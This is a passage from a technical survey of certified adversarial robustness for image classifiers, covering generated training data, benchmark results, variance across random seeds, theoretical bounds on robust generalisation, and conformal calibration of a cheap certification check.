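Altstidl and colleagues added images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The model had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. In each training epoch, 30% of the images were real and 70% were generated.

With up to 10 million generated images and twice as many epochs, SortNet without dropout reached a certified accuracy of 41.78%. Dropout had helped in training on real images alone, but with the generated images it lowered the best result to 41.32%. The certified accuracy of LOT, another of the four designs, rose from 64.39% to 69.05% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). Across the designs, networks that originally had a larger gap between ordinary training and test accuracy gained more from the generated images.

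The extra images considerably increased SortNet's certified radii on test images but slightly lowered its ordinary accuracy. With the same images, LOT's radii stayed about the same, but it classified more of the test images correctly. Certified accuracy can therefore rise without the network's answers becoming more stable.

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that limiting the Lipschitz constant can cause underfitting, so that even a network with many weights may be unable to fit the CIFAR-10 training set. They raised certified accuracy at the same $\ell_2$ radius from 70.0% to 75.6% by enlarging an existing design, and then to 78.1% by using more generated images of higher quality.

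The result depended heavily on the mix of training images. On real test photographs, the enlarged network reached 69.2% when trained only on real images, 75.4% when trained only on generated images, and 78.1% when trained on three generated images for every real one. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. A network with limited capacity uses much of it on unusual photographs and those close to the boundary between classes, so easier images leave more capacity for a robust boundary elsewhere.

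This experiment did use some outside information, because Hu and colleagues discarded the 20% of generated images that a separate classifier, trained on 940 million other pictures, rated least convincing. But in a comparison with equal numbers of real and generated images, this filter added only 0.4 points.

The two explanations are compatible. A network can classify its training images better than new ones and still have margins that are too small on both. Generated images can reduce that gap and also make large margins easier to achieve.

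Figures from Altstidl and colleagues show little improvement in certified accuracy after the first million generated images, although Brau and colleagues write that it improves steadily as more are added. The largest LOT network reached 68.93% with one million images, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. Brau and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Prach and Lampert, in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further improvement of that size would require twice as much data as the one before.

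### Certified accuracy in 2026

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares recent methods for $\ell_\infty$ certificates. Its own method, AD-CERT, starts from an adversarially trained network. A second network then learns to match, on attacked images, the class probabilities that the first gives on unaltered images, and an interval loss keeps the second network certifiable. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. All figures in the table are for images the networks had not trained on.

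| Data and $\ell_\infty$ radius | AD-CERT, ordinary accuracy | AD-CERT, under attack | AD-CERT, certified | Best other method, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 27.88% |

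SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network, is the exception at 8/255. Altstidl and colleagues trained it with generated images and reached 41.78%, which is higher than any figure in this comparison.

For AD-CERT, certified accuracy is at most 3.3 points below accuracy under attack, so a better proof technique could add no more than that to the same network. Most of the loss in accuracy comes from training the network to be certifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained network that AD-CERT learned from classifies 73.55% of unaltered images correctly and 41.99% under attack. The verifier couldn't certify this network on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, though the network may still be robust on some of them.

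For the $\ell_2$ norm, Hu and colleagues' best network has an ordinary accuracy of 87.0% and a certified accuracy of 78.1% at a radius of 0.14 and 53.5% at 0.42. Smoothed classifiers can have higher certified accuracy, but their certificates hold only with high probability. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the strongest smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 79.3% at a radius of 0.25, compared with 69.5% for their own network.

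Whether a new image receives a certificate depends much more on the image than on the training method. Mao and colleagues tried to certify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, using networks from six training methods. They found that 5,206 images received no certificate from any network and 2,268 received one from all six. If the methods had failed independently, those numbers would have been about 766 and 18.

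### Does a lucky network stay lucky?

Two networks can differ in certified accuracy even if they have the same design, data and training method. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the random seed, and another ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. For each network, they ran a verifier on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

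The ordinary accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but the share of images with a certificate at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

Le and Cao then split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for MNIST, but as low as 0.311 for Mars. They conclude that the seed that gives the most robust network on one test set may not give a more robust one on new data.

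The low correlation for Mars is weak evidence for this conclusion, because each half contains only 50 images. If a network's true rate is 62%, its rate on 50 randomly chosen images has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{50}}\approx0.069,$$

or about 7 points. The noise in this experiment is somewhat smaller, because all ten networks faced the same images. But at the radius with the lowest correlation, the networks' overall rates had a standard deviation of only 5.9 points, so chance could easily hide a lasting difference between them. The MNIST networks differed by far more, and their ranking hardly changed between halves. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.311 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

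The large spread on MNIST comes partly from the chosen radius. As the radius grew from 0.006 to 0.008, the average share of certified images fell from 81.6% to 22.3%, so small differences between networks have large effects in this range. A network with radii one sixth larger than average would certify roughly 82% of the images at 0.007 instead of 54%. Le and Cao also stopped training once a network reached a fixed test accuracy, so the networks may have trained for different lengths of time.

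Le and Cao's networks had only ordinary training, which doesn't reward robustness, and the radii were far below the 0.1 and 0.3 that certified training covers on MNIST. Mao and colleagues repeated their certified training with three seeds in every setting. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was at most 0.68 points, and at most 0.21 on MNIST. Le and Cao compare the spread across their own networks with improvements of up to 9.85 points reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. Since networks with certified training vary much less, this comparison gives little reason to doubt the larger improvements.

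Small improvements may not carry over to new data. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT is 0.32 points ahead of the next-best ReLU network, but the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 0.62 points for one of the methods that Mao and colleagues tested. None of the 11 papers that Le and Cao surveyed reported confidence intervals, which would help readers judge such differences.

### Data from a different source

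So far, the training and test images have come from the same source. Mao and colleagues also tested their MNIST networks on digits with 15 kinds of corruption that the networks had not seen in training. They divided each network's accuracy on the corrupted digits by its accuracy on clean ones.

Networks with certified training kept more of their accuracy than ordinary networks under many of the corruptions, including blur, noise and pixelation. They did worse when the brightness or contrast of the whole image changed, as did adversarially trained networks. Results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images were similar. Mao and colleagues attribute the worse results to the size of the changes. Both kinds of training protect a small region around each image, and a change in brightness easily moves the image outside it. For example, brightening a photograph by 20 levels moves every colour value by 20/255,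 well beyond a radius of 8/255.

Networks with higher certified accuracy on clean images were not reliably more accurate on corrupted ones. The tests measured ordinary accuracy on the corrupted images, so they don't show how many of the correct answers were certifiable.

Certificates remain valid for corrupted images, but certified accuracy can fall in two ways when the images come from a new source. Fewer images may receive a certificate at the required radius, or more certified answers may be wrong. Without correct labels, a user can detect only the first problem.

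Some changes to the images also lower the upper limit on certified radii for any classifier. If a classifier gives two images different answers, their certified regions can't overlap, so the two radii add up to at most the distance between the images. Halving the contrast of all images halves the distances between them, so it also halves this limit. Brightening all images by the same amount leaves the distances unchanged, as long as no pixel values are cut off at the maximum. A classifier that first subtracted the added brightness would keep all its answers and radii, so the weakness that Mao and colleagues found for brightness comes from what the networks learned.

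## Why can robustness on the training set fail to extend, and how much data would it take?

A training set may contain enough information to classify new images but not to classify them robustly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this can happen in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using a model simple enough to calculate by hand.

### One example or many

The model has two equally common classes in $d$ dimensions, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The centre of one class is a vector $\theta$ of length $\sqrt d$, and the centre of the other is $-\theta$. An input is the centre of its class plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry, where $\sigma$ may grow like $d^{1/4}$. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results:

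$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i=\theta+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g,$$

where $g$ is standard Gaussian noise. It classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of $\hat w\cdot x$.

Suppose $d=3072$, every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma=4$. After a single training example, the noise in each entry of $\hat w$ is four times as large as the signal. But the score adds up contributions from all the entries, so most of the noise cancels. The average score of a new input from class $+1$ is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 914, so the classifier misclassifies about 0.04% of new inputs.

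An attacker who can change every entry of the input by up to $\epsilon$ can lower this score by $\epsilon\|\hat w\|_1$, where $\|\hat w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\hat w$. The noise doesn't cancel in this sum. With one training example, the sum is about 10,100, so an attack with $\epsilon=0.5$ lowers the score by about 5,050 and causes an error on about 98% of inputs. With eight examples, the same attack lowers the score by only about 2,150, and the robust error drops to about 1%.

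With $n$ training examples, the noise contributes about $0.8\,d\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ to $\|\hat w\|_1$. The attack removes less than the signal $d$ only if $n$ is at least of order $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, which grows like $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ when $\sigma$ grows like $d^{1/4}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, for $\epsilon$ up to 1/4. They also proved that with fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%, which a classifier that always gives the same answer also achieves.

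To prove the lower bound, suppose that $\theta$ is itself drawn from a Gaussian. After seeing the training set, the best guess anyone could make at the centre $\theta$ is $\bar z=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\hat w$, which is the learner's average shrunk towards zero. It shrinks a lot when there are few examples and a lot of noise. Given the training set, new inputs of class $+1$ follow a Gaussian centred at $\bar z$, and those of class $-1$ follow a Gaussian of the same shape centred at $-\bar z$. If the attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from every input of class $+1$ and adds it to every input of class $-1$, the two distributions become identical, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The attacker can do this whenever no entry of $\bar z$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value.

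This attack uses one perturbation per class and works on new inputs against any classifier the learner produces, including nonlinear ones. Here vulnerability carries over between inputs and between models because every learner lacks the same information about the centres.

The lower bound describes a growth rate and doesn't give a usable number of examples for CIFAR-10. With $\sigma=4$ in 3,072 dimensions, the largest entry of $\bar z$ after one example is typically about 0.9. An attacker limited to 0.5 can't shift an entry that far, so the bound doesn't rule out any training-set size in the worked example.

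How much extra data robustness requires also depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every entry is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class centre slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, while linear classifiers need roughly $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every entry to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust as well. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits that networks needed to be robust, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

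Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of three image collections. Reaching a given accuracy under attack always took many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on unmodified images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, accuracy on unmodified images stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

### Bounds that hold for every classifier at once

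Unlike the Gaussian model, uniform convergence doesn't assume a particular distribution. It bounds the gap between training and test performance for all classifiers in a class simultaneously, and therefore for whichever one training selects.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, applied this idea to robust error. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match pure chance. Toss a coin $\xi_i=\pm1$ for each training example, and let $\ell_i(f)$ be the loss of classifier $f$ on that example under the worst allowed attack. The complexity is

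$$\mathfrak r=\mathbb E_\xi\Big[\sup_f\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\,\ell_i(f)\Big].$$

For losses between 0 and 1, the following holds for all $f$ in the class with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{robust test loss}\;\le\;\text{robust training loss}+2\mathfrak r+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$ the last term is only 0.02, so the guarantee depends on $\mathfrak r$.

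For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst attack reduces the score $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. If the $\ell_2$ norm of $w$ is at most $W$, then $\|w\|_1$ can be as large as $W\sqrt d$. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class's scores can fit random signs, and the sum of $n$ such signs is typically of order $\sqrt n$ rather than zero. Varying $\|w\|_1$ lets the attacked scores fit this imbalance, which adds a term of order $\epsilon W\sqrt{d/n}$ to the complexity. If $W$ limits $\|w\|_1$ directly, the factor $\sqrt d$ disappears. In experiments on MNIST, penalising $\|w\|_1$ reduced the robust generalisation gap. Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound with a factor of $\sqrt d$ for neural networks.

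This factor adds relatively little for photographs, because the ordinary complexity of a linear classifier grows with the Euclidean length of its inputs, which also grows like $\sqrt d$. If the colour values have a root mean square of 0.5, an attack limit of 8/255 adds less than a tenth to the complexity of the scores. An increase of that size can't explain why a network withstands nearly all attacks on its training images and fewer than half on new ones.

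High complexity also doesn't prove that the trained network has a large gap, since the bound has to cover every function in the class. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* that even without an attacker, such uniform bounds fail to explain why very large networks generalise.

### When the robust answer lies outside the class

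Adversarial training returns one classifier from a fixed class, such as all networks of a given design. Learning theorists call this proper learning. For ordinary error, proper learning succeeds with enough data whenever the class has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that proper learning can fail for robust error, even with a VC dimension of 1 and unlimited data.

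The counterexample starts from $3m$ inputs, all labelled $+1$, whose perturbation regions don't overlap. Each classifier in the hypothesis class outputs $+1$ everywhere except at $m$ points, one near each of $m$ of the inputs. The class contains such a classifier for every choice of $m$ inputs. No two classifiers make a mistake at the same point, so no two points can receive all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is 1.

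Now suppose the data come from only $2m$ of the inputs, and one classifier is robust on all of these. From $m$ examples, a learner can choose a classifier that is robust on those examples. But the examples don't determine which other inputs will occur in future, so this classifier will probably be fragile on many that do. Combining such constructions for every $m$ gives a problem on which proper learning fails at any sample size.

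A majority vote of any three of these classifiers is right everywhere, because no altered input fools more than one of them, but the vote isn't a member of the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner allowed to return votes succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every threat model. It trains classifiers robustly on small subsets of the data and combines them by boosting, which puts more weight on the inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong. In the worst case, their bound on the number of examples needed is exponential in the VC dimension.

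The counterexample rules out a general proof that proper learning generalises robustly, but it gives no reason to expect networks to behave like this class. Linear classifiers don't behave like it, because an attacker doesn't increase their VC dimension, a result that Yin and colleagues attribute to Cullina and colleagues.

### How large the network must be

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) studies how many weights a robust network needs, rather than how many training examples. If the classes are well separated, a ReLU network with roughly $Nd$ weights can be robust on all $N$ training inputs. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million weights, about as many as the memorising classifier needs. But robustness on new inputs can require a number of weights exponential in $d$, even if a flat boundary separates the classes.

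To prove this, they place inputs on a grid in $d-1$ dimensions. The last coordinate of each input is slightly above or slightly below ½, depending on its class. A classifier that uses only this coordinate makes no errors on the original inputs, but a tiny perturbation can change its output. A robust classifier has to determine each grid point's class from its position, and the classes can form any pattern on the grid. If differently labelled points are at least 0.212 apart, as in the CIFAR-10 training images, the bound for 3,072 dimensions is about $10^{345}$ weights, ignoring constant factors.

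The labels of real images aren't arranged arbitrarily. If MNIST digits were like the grid, no practical network could reach AD-CERT's certified accuracy on them. Li and colleagues also show that if the data lie on a surface of $k$ dimensions, a network of size exponential in roughly $k$ is enough. But in that theorem the attacker can only move an input to another point on the surface, while pixel attacks can also move it off the surface.

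Li and colleagues conjecture that the drop in robust accuracy on test images comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks, not from the training algorithms. Hu and colleagues' experiments with generated images count against this as the main cause, because they considerably raised the same network's certified accuracy by changing only the training images.

### The law of robustness

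Size also matters for fitting the training set smoothly. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke consider $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions whose labels contain some unpredictable noise, and a model with $p$ parameters. If the model's training error is clearly below the noise level, it must have memorised part of the noise. They proved that its Lipschitz constant is then, with high probability, at least of order

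$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. A model with about as many parameters as examples has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt d$, and getting it down to order 1 takes about $nd$ parameters.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see if the labels are coin tosses, $+1$ or $-1$. Fix one function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$. If the inputs have the concentration property described earlier, $f$ is close to its average on nearly all of them. It therefore can't take both values often, so it takes one of them with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. About half of the $n$ labels have that value, so the probability that $f$ matches them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least of order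 $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

Bubeck and Sellke show that the law is nearly the best possible by placing a smooth bump of the right height at every training example. This takes $n(d+1)$ parameters and gives a Lipschitz constant of order 1. The function is zero away from the training examples, so it is a smooth version of the memorising classifier. A model can therefore be smooth and have as many parameters as the law requires without having learned anything about new inputs.

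The law gives a minimum size for a smooth model, but that size is sensitive to the law's assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust ImageNet models would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. They called this discussion highly speculative because it rests on guesses about the effective dimension of photographs and what counts as noise.

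*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to inputs with a weaker form of concentration. The original rate still holds for models that aren't too large compared with the number of examples. For larger models, the proven minimum number of parameters for a smooth fit falls from about $nd$ to about $n\sqrt d$. For CIFAR-10, that is a drop from 154 million to 2.8 million, ignoring constants. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) assumes no concentration, but its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only like $n^{1/d}$. This factor is 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so the bound is useless there.

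More parameters don't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained. By the paper's measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust at any size.

### A smooth fit that fails on new data

Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust generalisation an open problem. More and colleagues took it up in 2026, starting from a short lemma about squared loss. Let $\widehat R_0$ and $\widehat R_\epsilon$ be the average squared loss on the training set without and with an attack of $\ell_2$ radius $\epsilon$, and let $R_0$ and $R_\epsilon$ be the same averages over the whole distribution. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, an attack changes its output by at most $L\epsilon$. For every training example and every allowed $\delta$,

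$$|f(x_i+\delta)-y_i|\;\le\;|f(x_i)-y_i|+L\epsilon .$$

Squaring both sides, averaging over the training set and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\widehat R_\epsilon(f)\;\le\;\Big(\sqrt{\widehat R_0(f)}+L\epsilon\Big)^2 .$$

For new data there is a bound in the other direction. An attack can only increase the loss, and no predictor can foresee label noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then

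$$R_\epsilon(f)\;\ge\;R_0(f)\;\ge\;\sigma^2 .$$

Suppose the label noise has variance 0.25, the model fits every training label perfectly, and $L\epsilon=0.1$. The robust training loss is then at most $(0+0.1)^2=0.01$, while the robust test loss is at least 0.25.

Labels of $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ chosen by coin toss have this variance. If the sign of $f$ is the predicted class, $f$ would have to move by 0.5 to change the prediction on a training example, so every training example has a certificate at five times the radius $\epsilon$. These certificates are all correct, but the prediction for a new input is right only half the time.

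The lemma proves that a smooth, certifiable fit to the training set can fail on new data, but this failure is ordinary overfitting and involves no attack. The floor of 0.25 applies to every predictor, including one that always returns zero and so can't be attacked. The guaranteed gap is 0.24 with the attack and 0.25 without it, so the lemma doesn't show that robustness generalises worse than accuracy. The floor would also be close to zero on images whose labels are nearly always clear.

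More and colleagues combine the lemma with Rademacher bounds to determine how smooth such a fit can be. For the class of all bounded functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they recover the $n^{1/d}$ rate. When they restrict the class to functions with small robust loss, the required Lipschitz constant also depends on the attack radius. Intuitively, with enough data, examples with conflicting labels lie so close together that no smooth function can fit them all. But in a high-dimensional case, with 3,072 dimensions and a noise variance of 0.25, the bound requires more than $10^{2700}$ examples, even if its unspecified constant is only 1. More and colleagues report no experiments.

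*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) splits the average generalisation gap of adversarial training into two parts. The first is the ordinary overfitting gap for training on the attacked images as if they were a fixed data set. The second, which is never negative, arises because the attacker adapts to the network. It is the network's loss on fresh data under attacks made for that network, minus its loss on the same data under attacks transferred from a network trained on that data. The proof assumes that network and attacker are in a kind of equilibrium, which holds for convex losses such as logistic regression but not necessarily for neural networks.

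### What unlabelled and generated data change

Bennouna and colleagues mention semi-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, as one response to the shortage. It helps in the Gaussian model because the classifier learned from one labelled example is wrong on only 0.04% of new inputs, so it will almost certainly label eight further inputs correctly. Averaging these eight gives a robust error of about 1%, as eight labelled examples did. Robustness still requires about $\sqrt d$ inputs as the dimension grows, but only one of them needs a label.

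Generating more data does not avoid the lower bound by Schmidt and colleagues if the generator has learned only from the training set. The bound covers every procedure that turns $n$ examples into a classifier, including one that trains a generator and then draws millions of images from it. In the Gaussian model, those images would cluster around the imperfect estimates of the centres made from the training set, so their average would be no closer to the true centres.

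Yet on CIFAR-10, images from a diffusion model trained only on the training set raised certified accuracy on new photographs. The generated images can't have added information about the distribution that the original 50,000 images lacked, so networks trained on the originals alone must have left some of the information in them unused. Those networks had therefore not reached the limit set by the amount of data. The diffusion model's design may also contribute, since it builds in assumptions about what images look like that the classifier's training lacks.

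## How can a guarantee cover future inputs that nobody has tested?

A certificate covers only one input and those near it, but certificates on a sample of inputs can be used to estimate how often future inputs will have one. Suppose that, after a network is finished, researchers draw $n$ new inputs from the same source as the inputs it will receive in use. Let $\hat p$ be the network's certified accuracy on this sample at radius $r$, and let $p$ be its true certified accuracy, the probability that a future input from that source is correctly classified and certified at that radius.

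### Counting certificates on held-out inputs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. Here it gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p\;\ge\;\hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. The true certified accuracy is then at most 1.2 percentage points below the measured one with 10,000 inputs, and at most 12 points below with 100. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

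For example, AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.08% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. If those images played no part in training or choosing the network, we can be 95% confident that it will correctly classify at least 63.8% of future images from the same source under every allowed perturbation. The network's accuracy of 68.39% under known attacks does not provide such a lower limit, because a stronger attack could reduce it.

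The inequality holds only if the network was fixed before the inputs were drawn, so it can't be applied to training images. The memorising classifier described earlier has a certificate at all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Putting $n=50{,}000$ and $\hat p=1$ into the formula would give a certified accuracy of at least 99.5%, but the true figure is about 10%. The 50,000 successes aren't independent evidence, because the classifier was built to produce them.

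Choosing a network by its test results causes a milder version of the same problem. If researchers pick the best of 1,000 networks using the same 10,000 images, the bound has to hold for all 1,000 at once, and the allowance grows from 1.2 to 2.2 points. This correction works only if the researchers fixed the list of candidates before looking at the results.

The tested inputs must also be drawn independently from the same source as the future inputs. Ten thousand frames from one drive through one town provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent photographs. If the source changes later, the bound no longer applies.

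Finally, every certificate in the count has to be valid. Tobler and colleagues showed that earlier certification programs for networks with Lipschitz bounds sometimes issued false certificates, which attackers could exploit. One cause is power iteration, a common way of estimating how much a layer can stretch its input. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language in which a computer checks that the code meets its specification. False smoothing certificates are easier to handle because their error rate is known. If each certificate is false with a probability of at most 0.1%, subtracting another 0.1 points from the bound is enough.

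### Choosing a threshold by conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts a system until its average failure rate is below a limit the user chooses, whereas a held-out bound describes the system as it is. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) develops the method from conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

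The system must have a setting $\lambda$ that makes it more cautious as it increases. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on input $i$, for example 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and suppose that raising $\lambda$ never increases it. Given $n$ calibration inputs and a limit $\alpha$, the method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\;\le\;\alpha .$$

Adding the 1 amounts to assuming that the next input will fail. With 999 calibration inputs and a limit of 5%, the method accepts a setting that fails on at most 49 of them. With fewer than 19 calibration inputs, no setting meets the condition, even with no failures, so the system has to use its most cautious setting.

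The proof assumes that the calibration inputs and the next input are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose someone knew all $n+1$ losses and picked the smallest setting $\lambda'$ that keeps their true average at or below $\alpha$. The next input is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is that average. The method's choice is at least as cautious as $\lambda'$, because it is calculated with the next input's loss set to the maximum, so its expected loss is also at most $\alpha$. This last step fails if more caution can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues give examples in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to its maximum.

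This argument doesn't depend on any property of the network. But it gives only a marginal guarantee, which bounds the failure rate averaged over future inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this average is also over the random choice of calibration inputs.

### A cheap check with a limited error rate

Zargarbashi and colleagues used conformal risk control to reduce the computation needed for certification. In their experiments, randomised smoothing normally runs the network on 2,000 noisy copies of each image. They replace this with a proxy, which runs the network on one noisy copy of the received image and approves the prediction if the score of the predicted class exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a prediction that an attack has changed.

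Counting false approvals exactly would require knowing which calibration images an attack could flip. Zargarbashi and colleagues instead run the full smoothing certificate on these images, of which they need only a few hundred, and count a failure whenever the proxy approves an image that has no certificate. This overstates the failure rate, since an image without a certificate may still be robust. The calibration images don't need labels, because the procedure only compares predictions with one another. But they can't come from the training set, because training images and future images aren't exchangeable once the network has been trained.

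Attacked images aren't exchangeable with unaltered calibration images either. But the proxy sees only a noisy copy of what it receives, so the smoothing argument applies to the proxy itself. If it approves noisy copies of the original image with probability $\beta$, an attack of norm $r$ can raise that probability to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta)+r/\sigma)$. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore calibrate to a stricter limit,

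$$\alpha_r=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac r\sigma\right),$$

which an attack can raise to $\alpha$ at most. This also holds for averages over many images, because the curve that bounds the attack's effect is concave.

The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with $\sigma=0.5$ and a limit of 5%. The error is the share of all images that the proxy approved but smoothing did not certify.

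| $\ell_2$ radius | Certified by smoothing | Approved by the proxy | Error | Stricter limit $\alpha_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.79% | 72.88% | 4.17% | 5.0% |
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | – | 0.08% |

At a radius of 0.14, the proxy approves four fifths as many images as smoothing certifies, and its check takes one network run instead of 1,950. Both methods use another 50 runs to choose the label, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. A user who wants more approvals can run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. This raises the share of approved images to 72.35% and takes an average of 829 runs per image. That share is higher than smoothing's 70.06% only because it includes the proxy's errors.

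The method becomes less useful as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.75, the stricter limit is so low that calibration would need about 1,200 images with no failures, but Zargarbashi and colleagues used at most 500.

They also attacked the proxy's inputs on CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.06 to 0.5. On average, the proxy falsely approved at most 0.7% of the attacked images. The attack was designed against smoothing, so one aimed at the proxy might do better, but it can't push the average false-approval rate above 5% as long as the assumptions hold.

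Deterministic certificates also need only one run and allow no false approvals. The best one in the comparison, from a 2026 network called LipNeXt, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at the same radius. With the proxy, 48.53% of images are both approved and correctly classified. This is about seven percentage points higher, but the proxy gives occasional false approvals.

### What an average leaves open

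The 5% limit is on wrong approvals as a share of all inputs, but a user who sees an approval wants to know how often approvals are wrong. At a radius of 0.14, 4.1% of the approved ImageNet images had no smoothing certificate. If such errors had reached the full 5% of inputs, they would have made up almost 9% of approvals.

Errors can also concentrate in some groups. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, the proxy's average error was 2.80%, below the stricter limit of 2.97%, but its error exceeded that limit for four of the ten classes and was highest for trucks, at 3.46%. The differences between classes were larger among approved images. The proxy approved only 23% of the cats, and 12% of those approvals lacked a certificate, compared with 3.8% for ships. Predictions with scores just above the threshold were the least reliable.

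Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each class. Each class then needs its own calibration images. A stricter limit of 2.97% requires at least 33 images per class, or 33,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. This would still not give a guarantee for a single image.

An unlucky draw of the calibration set can push the error rate above the chosen limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 random calibration sets for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 5% and no attack. With 100 images per set, the error averaged 5.02%, but its standard deviation was 2.29 percentage points, so many sets gave error rates well above 5%. With 5,000 images per set, the standard deviation was 0.45 points.

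For security, the most serious gap is that the guarantee assumes an attacker can perturb every input in the worst possible way but can't choose which inputs arrive. If the proxy can be fooled on 2% of images, an attacker who can find those images and submit only them succeeds every time, even though the 2% average is correct. The held-out bound on certified accuracy has the same weakness, since an attacker can pick images without certificates. Certifying each input when it arrives avoids this weakness because that guarantee holds for every approved input separately.

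### A guarantee for every possible input

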